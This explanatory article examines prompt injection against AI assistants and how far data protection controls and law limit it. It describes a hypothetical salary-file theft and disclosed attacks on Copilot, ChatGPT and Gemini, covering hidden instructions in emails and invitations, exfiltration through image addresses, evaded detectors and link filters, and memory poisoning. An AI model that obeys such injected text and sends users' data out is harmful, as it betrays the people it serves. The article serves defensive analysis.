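# Prompt injection and the limits of data protection for AI models

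## Data protection, language models and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker places wording in the text the model receives, the model follows it as an instruction, and the software does something its developer or user did not want. If the software can open files and send mail, it may release confidential data. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance for software developers, ranks prompt injection first among the attacks to consider when building on language models, according to David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

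Practitioners disagree about how far long-established data controls help against prompt injection. Some rely on these controls. Others rely on carefully written prompts, on models trained to resist injection (with detectors to catch what gets through), or on hard limits on what the system can do.

### What data protection aims at

Data protection controls govern who may read, copy, change or keep data. Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key, and access rights determine which accounts may open it. Minimisation means collecting only the data a task requires, and retention limits set a date for deleting it. Labels mark documents as confidential, and leak prevention software looks for such documents in outgoing traffic. Integrity checks show whether somebody has altered a file.

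Three of the aims behind these measures are standard in computer security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn what the data contain, integrity means that nobody tampers with the data, and availability means that people who need the data can get them in time. Data protection law adds lawful use, which means that an organisation should handle personal data only for purposes the law permits. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly sorts attacks on generative AI into availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises. It adds a category for misuse, in which someone gets round the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

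Most of the controls are designed to stop an attacker who lacks permission to access the data, such as someone who has stolen a laptop or guessed a password. NIST likewise defines a privacy compromise in terms of an attacker who seeks "unauthorized access" to restricted information. The defender's job is then to identify forbidden requests and refuse them. This approach has always been poorly suited to employees who misuse access they properly hold, and employers also rely on other means to deal with them, such as supervision and the threat of dismissal.

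### How an application assembles a prompt

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text. It does not open files or send mail by itself. The application builds a new prompt each time it calls the model.

The developer writes the system prompt, which sets the model's task and rules. The user's request follows. Many applications then add content fetched for that request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In NIST's example of a financial assistant, the system prompt calls for helpful and concise answers, the user asks for a company's net income in a certain quarter, and the application supplies financial documents from a database. When the user then asks about "their" operating cash flow, the model needs the earlier exchange to work out whose cash flow the user means. The model therefore receives the developer's rules, the earlier questions and answers,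 the new question and the retrieved documents together.

Developers combine instructions with other text crudely, by joining strings. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) found it somewhat surprising that people built products on GPT-3 this way. For example, a developer can make a translation service by putting a fixed sentence that requests a translation before whatever the customer types. The model processes the result as a single sequence, with no enforced boundary between the instructions and the material they apply to. That material usually includes untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the developer or user could have written, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool.

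An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by sending mail, running code or browsing. This connection also works through text. The developer describes each tool in the prompt, with its name, its purpose and the details it requires. When the model's output names a tool and fills in these details, ordinary code outside the model runs the tool. The application then adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer for the user. The model's output can therefore trigger an action before anyone has looked at it. Each result may also add text to the prompt that the user has never seen.

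### Direct and indirect injection, jailbreaks and prompt extraction

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Riley Goodside, whose experiments Willison reported, prompted GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was itself an instruction to ignore the task and print a taunt, and GPT-3 followed it. This harmed nobody, but a developer selling this as a translation service would have lost control of it to a customer.

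Prompt extraction exploits the same weakness to obtain the system prompt. In September 2022 a recruitment startup, remoteli.io, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* records that Twitter users got the bot to produce phrases of their choosing. Willison reproduces an exchange in which one of them got it to disclose its initial instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work in the "we" form. Those instructions were worth little, but Willison expected some companies to come to regard their prompts as valuable property, and NIST points out that a system prompt may contain security-relevant details.

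In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions reach the model through content it reads while working for someone else. In David C's example, a developer has instructed the model in a recruiter's system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling it to approve him for interview. The victim is the recruiter using the system. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that an injection works as long as the model parses it, even if a human can't read it. Search Engine Journal cites a May 2026 study that examined 196,682 CVs and found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them, but this figure doesn't show how many of the attempts led to an interview.

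A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules, and it needs no third party. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to the accounts that Willison collected, testers gave the model insecure code and asked for a security review, which it refused. It complied when they asked it to fix the code, and they then manually turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, thought the model had worked as intended, so it is disputed whether this was a jailbreak. Either way, the episode involved only a user and a model, with no third party inserting text.

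The term "prompt injection" has no settled meaning. Willison (2024) complained that people use it when they mean jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, depend on how the application is built. Prompt injection requires joining a developer's trusted text to untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, and Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a similar classification in an earlier NIST report a mistake. OWASP's definition is broader still, covering any user prompt that alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways.

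The dispute matters in practice to anyone with data to protect. A company that hears its supplier's model resists jailbreaks learns something about how the model responds to a hostile user, but much less about what happens when a well-meaning user receives an email containing malicious instructions.

### Where the term came from

Several people discovered the problem in 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the firm privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May. It made the report public on 22 September. On 13 May a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" was possible on services that wrap GPT-3, and Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term. Selvi (2022), an outsider, agrees on the main points in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, writing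 that Jon Cefalu reported the vulnerability in May and Goodside made it public in September.

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, the day after Goodside's posts, and his article made it common. He took it from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website inserts them into its own query, so the database executes them. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection. On 16 September, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew of no reliable way to prevent the new attack.

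In these first public examples, the attacker typed the text himself. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and showed that it reached much further. They built a mock assistant that could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. It used prepared content and had no link to real systems. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They put instructions in the page's code, where a reader would not see them.

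In one Bing Chat session, hidden text instructed the chatbot to learn the user's real name but didn't specify how. The researcher who played the user asked about the weather. The chatbot's replies moved on to plans for the next day, the user's work as a journalist, and then whether he wrote under his own name. Once he gave his name, the chatbot offered him a link with the name scrambled into the address. Clicking it would have sent the name to whoever ran the site. Bing Chat's filter ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but it let similar text through when it came from a web page.

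In a worse case, an incoming message caused the mock assistant to use its mail tools to read the user's address book and forward the message to the contacts in it, where other assistants might read it in turn. In another test, an injection caused the assistant to save the injected text in its stored notes. After a reset, the injection took effect again when the user asked for the last conversation.

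Greshake and colleagues demonstrate attacks but report no success rates. They tested models from early 2023, and their attempts to inject instructions into a code-completion tool were much less effective inside larger programs. The paper shows that these attacks are possible, but later measurements have to establish how often they succeed. The threats it lists include stolen data, falsified summaries and assistants made unusable, so someone with no direct access to a system can threaten its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Greshake and colleagues also expected attacks on personal assistants that read email, have access to personal data and can send messages.

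### The office assistant and the salary file

A hypothetical case of this kind shows what happens to the data controls. A manager uses an AI agent as an office assistant. It can read her mail, search the staff files and send mail for her. One of the staff files lists everyone's salary, and the company has protected it properly. The file is encrypted on a server, only the manager and two colleagues in personnel are allowed to open it, and the server logs each time it is opened. The assistant works under the manager's account because it needs her access rights to do its job.

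A manager receives an email from a stranger. It looks like a query about an invoice, but further down it contains instructions for her AI assistant to find the salary file and send it to an outside address. The manager does not read that far and asks the assistant to summarize her new mail.

The application joins the developer's rules, the manager's request and the text of the new messages, including the stranger's, into one prompt. Many models would ignore the stranger's lines, at least at the first attempt, but suppose this one follows them. Its output calls for a search of the staff files, and the application runs the search under the manager's account. The server confirms that the account has access, decrypts the file and returns it, so the salaries become part of the prompt. The model's next output calls for an email containing the figures to the outside address. The mail server allows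 it because the manager may write to people outside the company, as she regularly does, and the assistant then produces a summary of the morning's mail.

The stranger received the salaries by email without guessing a password or breaking encryption. He has no account with the company and no right to any of its files, but he got a program that has those rights to use them for him. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Every access was authorised, so the company's logs will show that an entitled account opened a file and an entitled account sent an email.

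## The case for relying on data protection controls

The main attraction of relying on data controls is that a language model cannot leak data it cannot reach. If the company had closed the salary file to the assistant, the stranger would not have got the file, however he worded his email. The company only has to decide which data the model may receive, which ordinary file permissions can enforce, and does not have to predict how the model will respond to hostile text.

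Relying on data protection controls is also practical, because many organisations already have the staff and software for them, and European law requires many of them for personal data. The controls also protect against burglars and colleagues who snoop, and against attacks nobody has thought of yet, since an attacker can't steal a file the company has already erased.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, comes close to making this argument. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) calls a framework for governing information "the most important measure" an organisation can adopt, then advises organisations to assume that failures will happen and prepare for them. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its domestic and foreign partners, calls its principles a robust foundation for securing AI data and notes that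 data security itself depends on basic cybersecurity. Neither agency claims that data controls are enough to stop prompt injection, but the more modest claim that they remove most of the harm is worth testing.

### The controls in the salary case

Companies encrypt data at rest, on disks and backups, and in transit across networks. This protects against a thief with a stolen disk or an eavesdropper on the line, but the salary case involves neither. The server decrypts the file because the request comes from an account with permission to read it. When the assistant emails the salaries out, encryption in transit protects them from eavesdroppers, but the stranger who receives them can still read them. Encryption would help if the company kept the key from the assistant, for example by making the manager type a password for this one file, but it would then be working as an access right.

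The server checks access rights at every request, which stops outsiders and colleagues without permission. Here it allows the request because the assistant uses the manager's account. Of all the controls, this one could have helped the most. If the assistant had had its own account, without access to the staff files, it would have found no salary file to send. But it also couldn't have helped the manager with salaries, which may be the help she wants during the annual pay review. It would still have to read her mailbox to summarise her mail, and the mailbox probably contains plenty that she wouldn't show a stranger.

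Minimisation leaves less data to lose. AEPD gives the example of an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, including everyone else's details, or ask the organiser about that one person. Minimisation does not depend on assumptions about the attacker, so it still helps against new attacks. If the manager's copy of the salary file covered only her own department, the stranger would get a dozen salaries instead of the whole company's.

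Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes and stores the list linking them separately. It is meant to protect against an attacker who gets the data without the list. The stranger would receive salaries with staff numbers instead of names, which is less harmful, provided the assistant can't also open the list. It may well be able to when using the manager's account. Job titles can also identify people, since most companies have only one finance director.

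Data loss prevention software detects leaks by looking for sensitivity labels and patterns such as bank account numbers. Companies use it mainly against careless or disloyal employees, but it has a real chance of stopping the theft because it examines what leaves the company, whoever sends it. If the assistant attached the labelled file, the software could block the message. In the salary case, however, the assistant put the figures in the body of an email, and a file's label does not automatically apply to new text that includes its contents. The software would have to recognise the salaries from the wording, which is harder if the model paraphrases or encodes them.

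NSA and its partners recommend that organisations generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, which would close this gap. Under that rule, anything the assistant wrote after opening the salary file would be confidential, and the mail server could refuse to send it outside. This would inconvenience the manager, because once the assistant had read one confidential file, it could no longer answer an ordinary supplier in the same session. The rule also protects only the routes on which somebody enforces it. AEPD describes attacks in which an agent puts stolen data into the web address of an image and then loads the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server without any email.

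Provenance records show where data came from and who has changed it. Engineers check integrity with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and a digital signature shows who vouched for a particular version. These measures are designed for attackers who tamper with data between a trusted source and its use. Developers apply them to training data, which nobody had touched in the salary case. An integrity check on the incoming email would confirm that it had arrived exactly as the stranger wrote it. A provenance record could mark the email as coming from outside the company, but this would prevent nothing unless another part of the system restricted what the assistant did after reading it.

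Retention limits leave less data for a later attacker to find. If a company deleted its old salary files, an attacker could no longer steal them, but the current file would still be exposed. Retention limits can matter more for an agent's stored notes, since deleting these on schedule would limit how long an injection could persist, like the one Greshake and colleagues got an assistant to save.

Logging deters people who fear being caught and helps investigators afterwards. In the salary case, however, the file server's log shows only that an authorized account opened the file. A log of the assistant's prompts and tool calls would be more useful, since it would show that the search for the salary file came straight after the stranger's email. But by the time anyone reads that log, the salary data has already leaked. The log also contains a lot of personal data, which the company has to protect.

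The table sets out the outcome for each control, assuming that the company has configured it in the usual way.

| Control | Attacker it assumes | Outcome in the salary case | Change that would make it help more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest and in transit | Thief with a disk, eavesdropper | None: the server decrypts the file for an entitled account | Keep the key out of the assistant's reach |
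| Access rights | Outsider, colleague without permission | None: the assistant uses the manager's rights | Give the assistant a narrower account |
| Minimisation | Any | Smaller loss | Leave out data the task does not need |
| Pseudonymisation | Someone with the data but not the list of names | Less harmful loss, if the list stays out of reach | Bar the assistant from the list |
| Labels and data loss prevention | Careless or disloyal employee | Might block an attachment, could miss copied text | Give output the same label as its input |
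| Provenance and integrity checks | Someone who tampers with data | None: the email is genuine and unaltered | Restrict actions after the model reads outside text |
| Retention limits | Later intruder | Saves old files, not the current one | Delete the agent's stored notes on schedule |
| Logging | Someone who fears being caught | Records the theft under the manager's name | Log prompts and tool calls, with alerts |

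Data controls can reduce the harm from prompt injection considerably, mainly by keeping data away from the assistant. They do much less to protect data that the assistant needs for its work, so their benefit depends on the job. An assistant that answers questions from a published catalogue has little to leak, whereas one that handles a manager's correspondence needs access to a great deal that could leak.

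### Poisoning, theft and excessive permissions

Data controls work better against several other risks to AI systems, such as poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious material in a model's training data. The NSA and its partners explain that a model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

Poisoning can be cheap. Some large collections of training images are lists of web addresses, and the curator does not control the sites. When the registration of a site's domain lapses, anyone can buy the domain and replace the images. Developers who download the collection later receive the replacements. According to NSA, an attacker can in many instances buy enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60. Hashes defeat this attack. The curator records a hash of each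 image, and the developer computes it again after downloading and discards any image that does not match.

Hashes are less help with Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times, twice a month. An attacker can make an edit shortly before the copy, leaving volunteers no time to correct it. One analysis that NSA cites estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The published copy would still match its hash, because the malicious edit was already in it when the hash was computed. NSA's remedies are to copy pages in random order or to freeze edits until somebody has reviewed them. Material gathered from the open web has no trusted curator and no original version from which to compute a hash. A hash can show that data have not changed since somebody recorded them, but not that they were harmless to begin with, and the same limitation applies to an email.

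Encryption and access rights were designed to prevent the theft of stored data, and they protect training data much as they protect other files. But an attacker can also work out details of the training data by studying a model's outputs, which is called model inversion. Encrypting the original files doesn't prevent this, but removing or anonymising personal details before training does because, as with the salary file, a model can't reveal details it never received.

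Excessive permissions cause harm even without an attacker. The AEPD warns that an agent deployed without a proper access policy may draw on emails and meeting minutes containing details of people unrelated to the task, or pass data to outside services. A folder mistakenly shared with a whole company may go unnoticed for years until an assistant that searches every available file finds it. Correcting the permissions prevents accidental disclosure and reduces the data a prompt injection can obtain.

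Separating an agent's memory has a similar benefit. AEPD describes a customer service agent that stores past complaints to answer new ones better. If all the cases share one memory, a customer might use prompt injection to extract information about other customers. With separate memories, the model would be just as easy to deceive, but the injection would expose only the customer's own case.

### What the GDPR requires

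The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, applies to most organisations in the EU that handle personal data. An organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, says the controller remains responsible when it uses an AI agent. The Dutch data protection authority took the same position in February 2026, when it warned about autonomous agents with broad access to systems, according to Covington's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

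Under the principles in Article 5, an organisation must have a lawful basis for using personal data, collect them for specified purposes and limit them to what those purposes require. It must keep them accurate, delete them when it no longer needs them, and protect them against unauthorised or unlawful processing and accidental loss. It must also be able to show that it does all this.

Article 25 requires organisations to build these principles into their systems from the start. By default, a system should process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. This limits how much data the organisation collects, how long it keeps them and who can access them. A company would find it hard to justify connecting an assistant to every file its user can open simply because that is the default setting.

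Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk and mentions encryption, pseudonymisation, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. It doesn't name particular attacks, but the organisation has to consider the risk of unauthorised disclosure by any technique. A company that knows about prompt injection therefore can't dismiss it on the grounds that the GDPR is older than the attack. The article doesn't prescribe a remedy, and what counts as appropriate depends partly on the state of the art and on cost.

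Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly processing that uses new technology. AEPD regards agents as new technology, but thinks the need for an assessment depends on the processing and the type of agent. An organisation that assessed the processing before it brought in an agent should review that assessment. An assessment that covers only stolen passwords and lost laptops would not cover the salary case.

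### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further because it covers how AI systems behave as well as the data they hold. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fifth paragraph requires them to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*). Security measures must include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, confidentiality attacks and inputs designed to make the model make mistakes.

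Hostile inputs need separate treatment because clean training data do not protect against them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model can perform as expected on ordinary inputs and still fail when someone alters an input. Provenance records and hashes for the training data do not show what inputs people will later send to the model.

Indirect injection fits the wording of Article 15 well. The stranger in the salary case is an unauthorised third party, and he alters how the assistant is used. Direct injection fits less clearly, because the attacker may be an authorised user. The article does not mention prompt injection by name, and its examples of hostile inputs, "adversarial examples or model evasion", come from older research, much of it on image recognition.

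The article covers only high-risk systems. A program that screens job applicants will normally count as one, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction would therefore be relevant. An assistant that only summarises a manager's mail would probably not be covered.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The amendment was made partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. Most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly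 afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Guidance from security agencies and regulators

The NSA published its guidance in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The guidance lists ten practices, which include nearly all the controls in the table, along with secure hardware and ongoing risk assessments.

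The guidance covers three risks in depth: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, the gradual change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate. It does not cover prompt injection in the same depth. NSA and its partners want data to be free of malicious content throughout a system's life, which could in principle include an email that an assistant reads. But the methods they recommend are mostly suited to datasets that somebody can inspect before use. For example, a company can ask a dataset supplier to certify that its product contains no known compromised data, but it can't realistically ask this of everyone who writes to its staff.

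Data protection authorities turned to AI agents soon afterwards. *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, by the Turkish law firm Egemenoglu, lists four publications, from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions (November 2025), the UK's Information Commissioner (January 2026), Spain's AEPD (February 2026) and Turkey's authority (March 2026). Ravia and Hammer (2026) note in *Spain Issues Comprehensive Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* that the 71-page Spanish guide is longer than the British one.

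AEPD covers manipulated inputs. It distinguishes direct from indirect injection and describes messages that take effect as soon as an agent reads them, without anyone clicking a link. It also warns that an attacker can move from one connected service to another by abusing the legitimate user's permissions. As a minimum safeguard, it would not let an agent read unchecked email, have unrestricted access to sensitive information and act automatically all at once. The assistant in the salary case does all three. Although this safeguard comes from a data protection authority, it goes beyond conventional data controls because it limits which powers an agent may combine.

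### The authorised program

Conventional data controls treat a program running under someone's account as acting for that person. The NSA defines data security as protection from "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction", and the GDPR also refers to unauthorised processing and disclosure. To enforce such rules, a computer must distinguish authorised requests from unauthorised ones, usually by checking which account made the request.

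This works well enough for most software. An ordinary mail program sends what its user tells it to send, because programmers decided in advance what each button does. It does not take instructions from incoming messages. But an assistant built on a language model chooses its next action from a prompt that may include a stranger's words, so the account no longer shows whose instructions it is following.

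The GDPR addresses people who misuse access they properly hold. Article 32 requires organisations to ensure that anyone working under their authority handles personal data only on their instructions. But this provision concerns natural persons, whom a company can train and discipline. An employee who received the stranger's email would probably wonder why someone asking about an invoice wanted the salary file.

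AEPD classes prompt injection as a threat from unauthorised processing. That is a sensible legal description of the salary case, since nobody with the right to approve it had agreed to send the stranger anything. But the file server treats the request as authorised.

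## Attacks that worked despite data controls

The office assistant that emailed out the salaries was hypothetical, but in 2025 and 2026 security researchers showed that similar attacks could make Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini release private data to an outsider. In each case the assistant was authorized to access the data, and the vendor already had at least one safeguard in place.

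### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office staff. When an employee asks a question, it searches her mailbox, files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal sites, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how his team at the security firm Aim Labs got data out of it from outside by sending an email.

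The attacker needed no account and could send the email from any address. Copilot would retrieve the email only if its search found the text relevant to the employee's question, so the researchers wrote a long email covering many subjects that staff tend to ask about. Once Copilot retrieved it, the attacker's instructions were in the same prompt as the company's documents. Copilot already had access to everything the employee could open.

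Copilot could not send mail, so the data had to leave through its answer. The injected instructions made it include an image and put the most sensitive data it could find in the image's web address. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser requested that address and sent the data without her clicking anything. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack.

Microsoft had three safeguards along this route. A detector screened incoming text for injections, but the researchers had worded the email as if it were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link. Copilot's web page could load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a service that fetched other addresses on request, so the data went through Microsoft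 to the attacker.

Aim Labs knew of no setting that a company's administrators could have used to prevent the attack. The firm reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The flaw became public in June, listed in the standard catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

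Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add that Microsoft began stripping those links and images from outside content, and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. They worked from public documents and ran no experiments, so their ratings of possible defences are informed guesses. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, yet their table rates this kind of restriction as failing against zero-click theft. The text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the prompt cannot influence the answer.

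### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web at the same time. The security company Radware found that this combination allowed an attack it named ShadowLeak.

The attacker hid a prompt injection in an email, in text too small or too pale for a person to notice. The agent already had access to the user's mailbox and a web browser. When the user asked it to research the day's emails, it read the attacker's email and a genuine one containing an employee's name and address. It then sent those details to the attacker's server by opening a URL that contained them.

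In EchoLeak the employee's own browser made the final request, but in ShadowLeak the request came from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI limited the addresses from which ChatGPT would display images on a user's screen, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open by itself. An employer's web filters and computer monitoring could not catch the request either, because it never crossed the employer's network. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory for businesses, points out that the company would have no evidence at its own network boundary to investigate afterwards.

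According to the longer technical account in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the agent at first refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the researchers presented the request as the user's wish. Later versions of the request worked some of the time, and the final one worked in every repeated test, though Radware does not give the number of tests. An attacker could practise in the same way on his own account, where failed attempts would have few consequences.

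Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. OpenAI also limited ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them. This was meant to stop the agent from adding someone's name to the end of a link.

By 26 September Radware had a way around the new rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that enters through an email or a file that the user shares with ChatGPT. ChatGPT could already access any services the user had connected, such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive or GitHub. The data again left in web requests from OpenAI's servers, but this time ChatGPT did not need to alter any address, so it never broke the link rule, which was in force throughout the attack.

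Bugcrowd, which receives vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links that come from emails, with some exceptions. This rule is broader than the one it replaced because it applies whether or not the agent changes the address.

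Radware also showed how ZombieAgent could spread. ChatGPT collected other people's addresses from the inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which could then send the same email to those addresses. Greshake and colleagues had made a mock assistant pass on an injection in 2023, but ChatGPT was a product with more than 800 million weekly users.

### Memory poisoning

The emails in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak affect the assistant only while they are in its prompt. If the employee deletes the email before asking her question, the attack fails. Memory poisoning lasts longer because the injection causes the assistant to save planted text in its long-term notes, which the application adds to the prompt in later sessions.

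ChatGPT's Memory feature, which is on by default, stores details about the user to improve later answers. In Radware's demonstration of ZombieAgent, text in a file that the user shared once made ChatGPT save two rules. The first was that whenever the user wrote a message, ChatGPT would look for an email from the attacker and follow its instructions. The second was that ChatGPT would save any sensitive information the user mentioned, giving the attacker more to steal later. Both rules still applied in new chats.

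Deleting the file does not undo this, because ChatGPT has already copied the rules into its memory. The user has to find and delete the memory entry, and may have no reason to look for it. Similarly, a company can remove a malicious email from every mailbox, but assistants that have already read it keep whatever they saved. An integrity check on the saved notes would not detect the problem, since ChatGPT wrote them itself using a feature meant for that purpose.

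OpenAI had anticipated part of the problem and prevented ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it was already using connected services, and from opening an attacker's web address that it found in memory. However, Radware discovered that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use the connected services.

Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports similar results in ChatGPT, with seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques that include ways to make an injection persist and to take private information from users' memories and chat history. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks that persist in agents, uses EchoLeak as a case study. EchoLeak's email could wait in a mailbox for a long time, but it stayed in one place, where an administrator could delete it. After memory poisoning, an investigator must also search what the assistant has written.

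### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in Gemini, Google's assistant, that involved no links. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Gemini could already read the victim's calendar, including her private meetings, and create events. The attack began when she asked an ordinary question about her schedule, because Gemini read the invitation while looking for the answer.

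Gemini then created an event and wrote a summary of her private meetings into its description, while giving her a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event. The data reached him without leaving Google Calendar, so a filter on web addresses or outgoing mail would not have caught it.

Google Calendar's privacy settings stopped the attacker from opening the private meetings directly, but the new event was visible to more people. Google also ran a separate model to detect malicious prompts. TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026) reports that this detector missed the attack because the instructions appeared safe. Users ask Gemini to summarise their meetings and create events, so neither request looks suspicious by itself.

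Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it, though The Hacker News gives no details of the change. Another company, SafeBreach, had already shown in August 2025 that a calendar invitation could make Gemini leak user data.

### Reprompt in consumer Copilot

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The attacker put instructions in a link to Microsoft's genuine website. Copilot lets a link contain a prompt, which it runs as soon as the page opens, as though the user had typed it. The victim had to click once. An assistant that ignored every instruction in emails and web pages could still have followed these instructions, because they arrived as the user's own request.

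Copilot already had access to the victim's signed-in session, including her name, location and past conversations. The session remained valid even if she closed the chat. Copilot sent data out by fetching web addresses on the attacker's server, and each reply from the server could contain the next instruction, so inspecting the original link would not show what the attacker had taken.

Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from outgoing requests, but it applied only to the first request. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited it this way to keep the product fast. Microsoft patched the flaw, and business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were never exposed to it. Varonis advises consumers to click only on links they trust, but this would not have helped much here because the link led to Microsoft.

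In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which used the same kind of prepared link against the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product for businesses. The Next Web reports that one click could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as critical.

### Evidence of real attacks

All these cases are demonstrations by researchers. The technical findings are well supported, because the vendors fixed the flaws and Bugcrowd independently reproduced ZombieAgent. They show that an outsider could have taken data from real products, but not that anyone did, and the researchers name no victim in their reports.

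Descriptions of these flaws can obscure whether anyone has used them in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a commercial product. Their timeline records no use by criminals. According to SC Media, Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

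Public incident databases are also unreliable. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), data theft occurred before OpenAI's fix. Radware's report describes only the company's own demonstrations, so the summary is weak evidence of a theft. Another OECD entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), classifies a set of patched flaws as an "AI Incident" while noting that nobody had reported any theft. Counting such entries as attacks overstates how often attacks happen.

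Security vendors can count the texts their detectors flag, but these counts may include false alarms and researchers' tests, and they leave out every attack the detectors missed. A count by Microsoft's detector, for example, would not have included EchoLeak's email. Vendors also have a commercial interest in the size of the threat. Aim Labs, Radware and Varonis all promote their protection products alongside their findings. That doesn't make the flaws less real, but it is a reason to want independent figures on how often criminals exploit them.

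Varonis describes Dolphin X, a program that steals data from Windows computers and includes an AI feature to help the criminals who operate it choose victims. The feature is part of the criminals' own tool, so it is not evidence that they inject instructions into other people's assistants.

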